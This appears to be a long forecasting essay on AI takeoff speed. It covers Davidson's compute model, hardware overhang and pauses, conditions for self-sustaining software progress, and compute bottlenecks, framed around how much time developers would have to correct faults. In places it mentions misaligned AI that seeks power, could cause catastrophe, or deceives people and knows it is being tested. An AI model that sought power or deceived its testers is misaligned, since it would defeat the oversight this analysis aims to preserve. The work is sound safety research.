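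Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably use AI for the task within a year if they made it a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, whether or not anyone had yet deployed it that widely.

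Davidson's middle guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He adapted the figure from Ajeya Cotra's earlier work, which drew on analogies with biology, and he calls it highly uncertain. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

With a training requirement this large, the first human-level system may start as an enormous number of copies, even if chips are the last thing to arrive. If the training run takes four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the developer's machines must perform the equivalent of 10²⁹ operations a second. Davidson guesses that running one copy takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the same machines could run 10¹³ copies, or ten trillion, once training ended.

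Davidson's best guess is that training a system for all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. One clue is that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. He thinks two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would require about 100,000 times as much effective compute.

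Data on human brain size suggest a smaller gap in training compute between AI that could automate a fifth of the economy's mental work and AI that could automate all of it. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 points higher on IQ tests. If that held over a much wider range, a tenfold increase in brain size would add about 120 points, and a tenfold larger model needs roughly 100 times the training compute. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may be much better at some tasks than at others, so it could automate the first fifth long before the rest.

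**The equation for growth.** To find how quickly developers would cross the gap, Davidson splits effective compute into three parts:

effective compute = software efficiency × price-performance × spending on the largest run

Because the parts multiply, their continuous growth rates add. He then needs to estimate how each of them will grow.

**The research equations.** Davidson fits similar equations to the history of hardware and software research:

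price-performance ∝ (cumulative hardware research)⁵

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

Doubling cumulative hardware research multiplies price-performance by 32, while doubling cumulative software research multiplies software efficiency by only about 2.4. But the hardware total is already large, so it is slow to double. It had recently grown by about 5% a year, enough to double price-performance roughly every three years. Even if annual spending on hardware research began to grow at 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Software research is easier to expand quickly. Davidson expects its cumulative total to grow by 25% a year, which would double software efficiency in about 2.2 years.

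Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run rises rapidly until it reaches a limit. The rising share matters most in short takeoffs, because increasing it doesn't require new factories.

As AI takes over research tasks, it speeds up the work that produces better AI. If AI does half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running large numbers of AI workers on the automated half raises output further, but the tasks still done by people limit the gain. Davidson's best guess is that automating a share *x* of tasks speeds up the work by a factor between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

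Research also needs physical resources that more thinking can't replace. Hardware researchers need laboratories and machinery, and software researchers need *experimental compute*, the computing power for testing ideas, so a shortage of chips can slow software progress too. Davidson includes both limits, though there is little evidence for how strong they are. He calls his ceiling for hardware research, about 100 times the normal pace, a "wild guess".

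### A median of about three years

Davidson estimated that takeoff would last about 8 years, assuming simple growth rates and no help from AI. The extra bottlenecks in his more detailed model raised the estimate to 12 years, and accounting for AI automation then lowered it to about 5. He also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5.

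A takeoff of 2.9 years allows 11 three-month rounds of correction, one of 0.8 years allows 3, and one of 12.5 years allows 50. But much more would change during some rounds than others. Ten years before full automation, price-performance and software efficiency each double about every three years in the median simulation. In the final year, price-performance doubles in 0.3 years and software efficiency in 0.2. Hardware progress is slow in this model only until AI can do much of the hardware research. Multiplying the two gains gives a fourfold rise in effective compute during one three-month round, even without extra spending, though this is only roughly right because Davidson calculated each median separately.

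The time for learning from dangerous behaviour could be shorter than takeoff as a whole. The full *Takeoff speeds report* mentions a more relevant interval, from the first misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power to the first AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, but the model cannot estimate it directly. In setting out the strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson argues that clear warnings would probably come after the 20% mark, and AI's ability to kill everyone before the 100% mark.

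The most important input was the compute needed for full automation, followed by the size of the gap. The next most important were how far doubling a research team falls short of doubling its progress, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. When Davidson reran the model with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

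This result conflicts with the conclusion that early AI would arrive gradually. That conclusion holds only if developers are already spending nearly as much as they can, as Shulman and Sandberg assumed the first project would be. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run could still increase its share of the world's chips by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If human-level AI turned out to be easy, it would arrive while developers could still greatly increase that share, and a developer could cross the gap mainly by using more of the existing chips.

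Davidson adjusted the model's results for things it ignored, including delays in putting AI to work and the possibility of a sudden jump. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten. Even if progress were perfectly continuous, he put the chance that takeoff would last less than a year at about 15%. He thought a takeoff of more than ten years was hard to defend unless full automation needed an extremely large amount of compute, at least 10³⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms.

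### What freezing software would do

Davidson's simple growth rates, which exclude any help from AI, show roughly how much time developers would gain if software stopped improving at the start of takeoff. The gap consists of four tenfold steps, and he assumes that the largest training run's rising share of chips covers one of them. Software, price-performance and total spending on chips must cover the other three. Together they cover about 0.4 of a step a year, so this takes about 8 years. Software contributes about 0.13 of a step a year, and without it takeoff would last about 11 years. If spending also stood still and price-performance doubled every three years, better chips alone would need about 40 years to cover all four steps.

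The second column of estimates in the table uses the same calculation with the rounded recent growth rates from earlier: a factor of 1.4 a year for price-performance, 4 for training compute and 3 for software.

| What keeps growing | Takeoff at Davidson's 2023 rates | Takeoff at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Software, chips and spending | about 8 years | just under 4 years |
| Chips and spending | about 11 years | between 6 and 7 years |
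| Chips only | about 40 years | about 27 years |

Freezing software therefore adds three or four years in either column, and freezing budgets as well adds another two or three decades. If each round of trial and error takes three months, there would be time for roughly 27 to 45 rounds when only software is frozen (hardware-driven growth in the loose sense), and about 110 to 160 when budgets are frozen too (the strict sense).

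The times in both columns are too long, because they leave out AI's help with research. A freeze on AI software wouldn't stop existing systems from designing better chips. On the other hand, training compute can't quadruple every year forever. Crossing the whole gap that way would take 10,000 times as much computing power, along with the money, factories and electricity to provide it.

### Assumptions that events since 2023 have overtaken

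When Davidson wrote his report, investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and he treated a rapid rise as still to come. Anthropic's compute budget alone is now that large, and Grok 4's training run used about 170 times as many operations as the largest run in his report. The rapid rise in investment has clearly begun, whatever share of tasks AI can now automate.

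Davidson's rate for software also looks too low. Most measurements available to him showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he deliberately assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter most. If software efficiency now triples each year, as in the table, it doubles in under eight months. Davidson wrote that assuming a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster. His median date for full automation, 2043, therefore rests partly on outdated inputs.

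The size of the gap is still uncertain because nobody has measured what fraction of the world's paid cognitive work AI could readily take over. It is also unclear whether the takeoff Davidson describes has begun.

Newer models often measure takeoff from a different starting point. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures it from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5 years at full speed. This isn't directly comparable with Davidson's three years, because an AI that can do all software engineering may be well past his 20% mark. Epoch AI has built an economic model called GATE, in which investment pays for the computing power to train and run AI, and automation feeds back into further growth.

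### The dispute over overhang and pauses

Some people who worry about AI nonetheless argue, because of hardware overhang, that developers should move as fast as possible. They reason that if the best systems always need a large share of the world's chips, a new idea can't suddenly allow thousands of them to run on idle machines. Capability would then rise gradually enough for people to adapt. A pause, in their view, would let idle chips pile up and make progress more abrupt when development resumed.

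Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human was gradual from one generation to the next but very fast on the scale of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand faster successors run. They think there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses only as much as a large light bulb.

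Their other technical objection is harder to answer. The chips that train a system can then run many copies of it, so a developer that races to use all its chips creates its own overhang. Davidson's figure of ten trillion copies may be far too high or too low, but this overhang appears whenever training a system takes much more compute than running it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a rapid succession of smarter systems would teach anyone how to make AI safe, because nobody knows how to align AI and building more AIs sooner doesn't solve that. They report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that racing reduces an overhang only if the racers don't also enlarge the stock of chips.

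Both sides assume that developers can simply use up an overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, questions this by dividing the overhang into room for more spending, better chips and better software. In its model, takeoff begins when combined progress on all three reaches a fixed total. A developer that reaches the total by spending more has therefore made less progress on chips or software. If the shortfall is in software, AI researchers can later make the missing improvements very quickly.

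The author compared two paths to that total. When developers used up their room for spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose only from 25.5 to 28 tenfold steps a year. When the author accounted for the fact that a bigger training cluster could run more AI researchers, it rose from 24 to 52. Pausing software research while spending and chips continued to grow would have a similar effect. The maximum speed also rose when the author increased the growth of spending in Davidson's interactive model.

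These figures are useful only for their direction, because the author set several inputs arbitrarily, stresses that the speeds aren't predictions, and measured takeoff's peak speed rather than its length. One critic commented on the post that the room for spending doubles every couple of years as chip production grows, so raising spending early uses up room that would otherwise be larger later. That restores part of the case for spending early, but it doesn't address the software that remains undiscovered.

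What happens to the chips during a pause therefore matters a great deal. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes this easy to calculate. The pace of capability progress equals research productivity, which rises as AI improves, times the square root of research compute. Compute doubles every six months, so the pace at any given level of capability doubles every year. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan sets the inputs so that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress speeds up so much that the second half of the capability scale takes only the last 3 months.

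If developers paused for a year at the start of that takeoff while chips kept accumulating, then under Gan's equations takeoff would last about 11 months afterwards instead of 18, so the pause would delay its end by only 5 months. Developers would gain a year, or four three-month rounds, to correct a system that isn't getting stronger, but would lose about two rounds from the period of rapid change. If the stock of chips also stayed fixed during the pause, takeoff would still last 18 months afterwards. If compute never grew after the start of takeoff, takeoff would last about 32 months without any pause.

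Whether the trade is a good one depends on when the dangerous fault appears. A pause is most useful if developers already have a system that shows the fault, because they can spend the whole year on it. If the fault appears only in stronger systems, they wait a year to see it and have less time to work on it when they do. Gan's model makes the pause look better than this, because safety research continues throughout and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, and Gan presents it as an illustration.

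Growing compute also makes a pause harder to keep. Gan imagines two countries that agree to pause while one is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of compute growth, it would need fewer than 6, which leaves the other country less time to detect the cheating and respond. In his main example, after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months. A freeze on chips would address this problem too, but it would have to cover a supply that companies are spending enormous sums to expand.

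### What the models leave out

None of these models represents a correction round. Davidson's model doesn't cover whether AI deceives people or knows it is being tested, so readers can't tell from a ten-year run what developers would learn in that time. Gan's model includes safety as a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk at every later level of capability. This assumes that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which people who worry about the first critical try dispute.

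Davidson also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. A shortage of either could make takeoff slower than he estimates, and a quick way to produce more could make it faster. He ignores most of the delays between developing a system and using it. He also assumes no unusually large effort to slow down, though he thinks people should make one.

The model's most serious omission is new paradigms. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later discoveries only reduce that amount gradually. A fundamentally different way of building AI could make his requirement of 10³⁶ operations irrelevant. He gives about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning one equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. That estimate may be too low or too high, because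 an equation fitted to progress within one paradigm can't predict the arrival of the next.

The human brain suggests how large such a jump could be. A common estimate, which Davidson uses, is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 years that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, or one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, and it may be wrong by a large factor. But if researchers discovered how to make machines learn that efficiently, they wouldn't have to wait for better chips. Years of slow hardware-driven growth would only have given them more machines to use the discovery on.

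## When software progress could speed itself up without more hardware

Software could also advance faster than slowly improving hardware without any single great discovery. If AI systems took over AI research, growth that had kept pace with chip engineering could turn into trajectory (d), in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two stages. In the first, AI becomes able to do every part of AI research, and progress speeds up at once because a developer can run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the second, progress keeps speeding up only if the feedback loop from better AI to faster research outweighs diminishing returns, which arise because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability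 in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a good deal but can only be done once.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but argue that even if AI research were completely automated, progress could fizzle out if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the number of automated researchers.

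### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the contest using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

Suppose software efficiency rises by 1% while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The growth rate of software efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. The level has just risen by 1%, so growth speeds up only if the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%. The improvement changes in two ways:

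- Directly, it changes by *a*%, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find.
- Indirectly, better software raises capability by *c*%. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by *e*%, and each 1% of extra effort raises the yearly improvement by *p*%.

Growth therefore accelerates if

a + (p × e × c) > 1

In other industries *a* is well below 1. Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

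p/(1 − a) × e × c > 1

or, in words,

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research effort. It already allows for improvements getting harder to find. If the whole product is 1.2, an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and so on. If it is 0.5, the further gains are 0.5%, then 0.25%, and they soon shrink to almost nothing.

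When software improves at a steady rate, the **return to research** equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

**The response of capability.** The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, with a hundredth of a point counted as 1%. Across past models, 1% more training compute went with a score about 0.065 points higher, which counts as 6.5%, so the response is 6.5. A tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 15 points. The estimate assumes that a given percentage improvement in software raises the score as much as the same percentage increase in compute.

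**The response of research effort.** Nobody has properly measured how much research effort rises with each ECI point, so they treat it as an unknown, *x*, and calculate how large it would have to be. The condition becomes 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, which holds when *x* is above about 0.15, meaning that one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research about 15% more productive.

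Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. That makes the product about 0.56, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

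A loop that falls short of 1 can still remove much of the time available for correction. At 0.56, every 1% improvement from outside the loop eventually becomes about 2.3%, because 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … is about 2.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the mathematics of this kind of growth, also points out that self-improvement could bring important gains without being explosive.

### How easily the verdict changes

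Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows are very uncertain, and a different estimate can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold rate, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates about 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. They cite his estimate but don't repeat their calculation with it. If research effort still triples each year, his estimate raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% a point to about 7%. The reported 9% is then enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion reverses once software efficiency grows about sevenfold a year.

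The table repeats the calculation for two sizes of productivity gain over the same 16 points. Progress speeds itself up when the strength of the loop is above 1.

| Software efficiency, per year | Research effort, per year | Needed gain in effort per ECI point | Strength of loop, twofold gain | Strength of loop, fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 3× | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |
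| 10× | 5× | 11% | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Only one of the six combinations gives self-sustaining acceleration, and it relies on the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Staff productivity is also only part of research effort. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

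Research effort may also be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues say implies much faster growth in effort. Even if running these systems made up only 5% of research spending, it would have raised the growth of effort from 3 times a year to more than 4 times a year during those months. Faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return on research, because it means the same improvement took more research. If software improves tenfold a year and effort grows by more than about 3.7 times a year, the estimate again implies that software progress could not speed itself up without more hardware.

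Other evidence suggests the loop could be stronger than 0.56. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each would have been worth about 17%, above even the stricter threshold. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, the 2025 models did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

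It's also unclear whether past software gains would have occurred on fixed hardware, since some improvements may help only in larger training runs. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether acceleration has begun. It is more useful for identifying the measurements that would settle the question, most of which AI companies could make from their own records.

### The pace once AI does all the research

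The condition becomes simpler if AI does all AI research and we ignore the need for experiments. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it, which implies a return above 1.

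Tadepalli compares several published estimates of the return. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Other researchers estimated 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from image recognition, and 1.89 from language models, mostly with wide margins of error. These differences greatly affect the time available. With a return of 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 29% less time than the one before, while with a return of 0.8 it takes about 19% longer.

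If the first doubling after full automation takes six months, as recent ones have, and a correction round takes three months, the figures in the table depend only on the returns.

| Return to research | Time for a thousandfold gain in software | Rounds in that time | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 12 years | 49 | more than 2 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 20 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | about 3 years | 12 | about 2 months |
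| 2 | about 20 months | 6 | about 8 days |

Eth and Davidson stress that this kind of growth doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, so progress could stay roughly continuous throughout an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson don't estimate how far such an explosion would go. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* summarises a later estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They think the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both compute and software. During the explosion, software alone would produce this much progress, and any growth in compute would add to it.

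At the illustrative growth rate of 12-fold a year from compute and software together, effective compute roughly doubles during a three-month round. If developers made three years of progress in one year, it would grow more than sixfold in each round, and if they made ten years of progress in one year, about 500-fold.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) base their estimate on the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the returns to research, how far software is from its physical limits, and how much efficiency is lost when many researchers work in parallel. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Replying to a comment on the LessWrong version, one of them called the estimates of software's limits especially speculative. He agreed that a wider range would be fair and would make very dramatic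 intelligence explosions more likely.

They also quote Ryan Greenblatt's guess at what a millionfold gain might look like. A developer that started with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, might end with 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. At that speed, each would do 30 years of thinking during one three-month round. If some of them worked reliably on safety, much more safety work could get done in a round than is possible today, but people would first have to know that they could trust those systems.

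### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Most models of this loop treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible for AI because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

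His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI became extremely efficient but could do only half the tasks, research could never go more than about six times as fast under his assumptions. If AI could do more and more tasks but didn't become more efficient, the developer would have to spread the same computing power over more work.

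Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs, and the length models can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes a little under half of this trend to software, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He bases his estimate of efficiency gains mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions has fallen.

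In his units, an explosion requires each kind of progress to have a return above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the outcome depends largely on how quickly running AI becomes more efficient. He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. In the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

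Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion to Cunningham and colleagues by a different method. The existing data are consistent with both an explosion and no explosion, and the most important missing figure is how quickly software is becoming more efficient. Tadepalli suggests that, on his central estimates, slowing efficiency gains by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion. But the plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government couldn't know whether 6% was enough. His model also leaves out experimental compute.

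### Whether experiments would hold research back

A developer with millions of automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips might not have enough computing power to test the researchers' ideas. This is the main argument that hardware would still limit how fast AI improves after AI took over research. The argument depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, but they may still need large runs to find out which ideas work in a leading model.

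*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate from company spending how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, which is called their *elasticity of substitution*. Since 2014, computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other, while keeping the two in nearly the same proportion suggests the company needs both. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible if returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce eventually holds research back.

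They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using total research compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so thinking could largely replace computing power. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the company's leading models, which become more expensive as the models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

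The two results support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A ratio of nine to one instead of one to three would matter little if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In one check, Whitfill and Wu also calculated compute prices differently, and the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line.

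Eth and Davidson think developers could work around the shortage, because better algorithms have let researchers run experiments on less hardware in the past. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a more efficient algorithm also improves the leading model on the same chips. If researchers always need to test ideas near the size of the latest model, each test takes as much hardware as before. Eth and Davidson's workaround therefore works only if results from small experiments carry over to large models, and AI systems might become much better than people at predicting when they do.

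Training time is another obstacle. A new model can take months to train, so automated researchers might find hundreds of improvements before any of them produced a better researcher. Developers could use some of the gains to shorten training. If software became 16 times more efficient, they could repeat a four-month run in about a week, but the new model would be no better than the last. Developers have to divide each gain between faster training and better models, which should slow the feedback loop without necessarily stopping it. Shorter runs may also encourage them to cut testing time, since a three-month round of correction would take far longer than a one-week training run.

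Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the further difficulty that AI researchers working in parallel may not speed up progress in proportion to their number. Results from the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier suggest something similar. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing in a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup. This evidence comes from one small contest and a single agent's run, and later agents may do better.

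AI may also accelerate only some parts of the work. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even a hundredfold improvement in the first process wouldn't quite halve the total cost. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI will very likely help unevenly enough to cause some. Developers could complete correction rounds in the pauses between spurts, although they might not know at the start of a pause how long it would last.

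### Slower loops through chips and money

If a shortage of compute did stop a software explosion, progress could still speed up through hardware. AI systems could design better chips, run chip factories more efficiently, or earn the money to buy more chips. This growth could accelerate in the strict sense if AI improves chip design, and in the loose sense if it raises budgets.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Together, the loops can make growth explosive even if no single loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In the paper's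 simulation, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to runaway growth within six years. Shortages don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

One of the loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs no software progress. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more training compute, which produces more capable models. The same figure of 6.5 describes how capability responds to compute, so this loop can sustain itself if each extra ECI point raises revenue by about 15% and spending on chips rises in step with revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's best models have gained at least 10 ECI points a year since early 2025, and at that pace threefold revenue growth works out to about 11% per point.

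That is surprisingly close to 15%, but the comparison is very rough. Companies can raise revenue by finding new customers for existing models, and much of the money for chips comes from investors. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than the average. Across the economy, the loop looks far weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

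Hardware loops start more slowly because each turn requires construction, which opponents can see and stop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI developers would probably have time for several rounds of correction in the early turns of such a loop.

Forethought cautions against relying on a slow start, because explosions that involve chip technology and chip production might begin more gradually than a software explosion but could still become very fast. Each loop could multiply effective compute by a factor of 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ before reaching physical limits. Forethought also expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, while growth that depends on many industries would spread it more widely. If so, slower growth through hardware would give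 people more time at the beginning and leave more of them able to intervene.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Automated research could also make AI much better at a few things and only slightly better at everything else. To keep the software loop going, AI needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration in these abilities *narrow* and one that extends to most economically useful work *broad*. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other fields where computers can quickly check answers. For example, AI might solve old mathematical problems but get little better at managing a building site.

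Overseers could easily miss a narrow acceleration, because employment, economic output and scores on tests of general ability might hardly change, and chip counts wouldn't reveal it. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on training compute would soon go out of date, because models just below a legal threshold would keep getting more capable. They recommend monitoring companies' research and testing the most powerful systems companies use internally, including unreleased ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also makes information about the automation of AI research its first priority.

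A narrow acceleration might leave more time before AI could do the wide range of tasks a takeover would require. But it could produce dangerous abilities, since a system that is superhuman at writing software may also be very good at breaking into computers. The acceleration could also broaden with little warning. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while only trying to improve a benchmark score, discovers how to make models learn from far fewer examples. Other abilities might then improve quickly, even though people had seen no reason for alarm.

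People would notice a broad acceleration much sooner, because AI would be changing many kinds of work at once, but they would have less time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues expect sudden increases in capability to leave less time for technical and social safeguards, and small gaps between developers to become large. Laws and public institutions might also fall behind. Early notice would help only if governments or developers had already decided how to respond.

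Trial and error could become harder if AI sped up only some parts of AI research. AI systems that are best at work with quickly checkable answers can make training cheaper long before they can judge whether another system has the right aims, because no simple test measures that. Systems might then improve faster while developers still corrected faults at roughly the same speed as before.

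## What past records show about the sources of AI progress

Whether software could speed up its own improvement depends heavily on how fast it already improves, which researchers have tried to estimate from the models released so far. The same data can be used to estimate roughly how much past progress came from compute, and so how much slower AI would have advanced if developers had added compute without improving the software.

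### Two ways to estimate software progress

Researchers need to know how much compute went into training each model, how capable it is, and when it came out. Companies often keep the amount of compute secret. Capability is hard to track for long because models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, and then the scores have little room to rise.

The more direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Suppose one developer reaches a certain score in January 2024 with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later another reaches it with 2 × 10²⁴. The compute needed has fallen to a fifth, so software has improved 5× in a year. With more models, researchers fit a line through those that set a new efficiency record and read the yearly rate of improvement from its slope.

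There are usually too few models of similar capability to fit a reliable line. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten overlapping bands of capability, with 6 to 12 models in each. Their estimates of the yearly software gain ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and two partly overlapping bands gave 400× and 10×. They also note that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would give the absurd result that software improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

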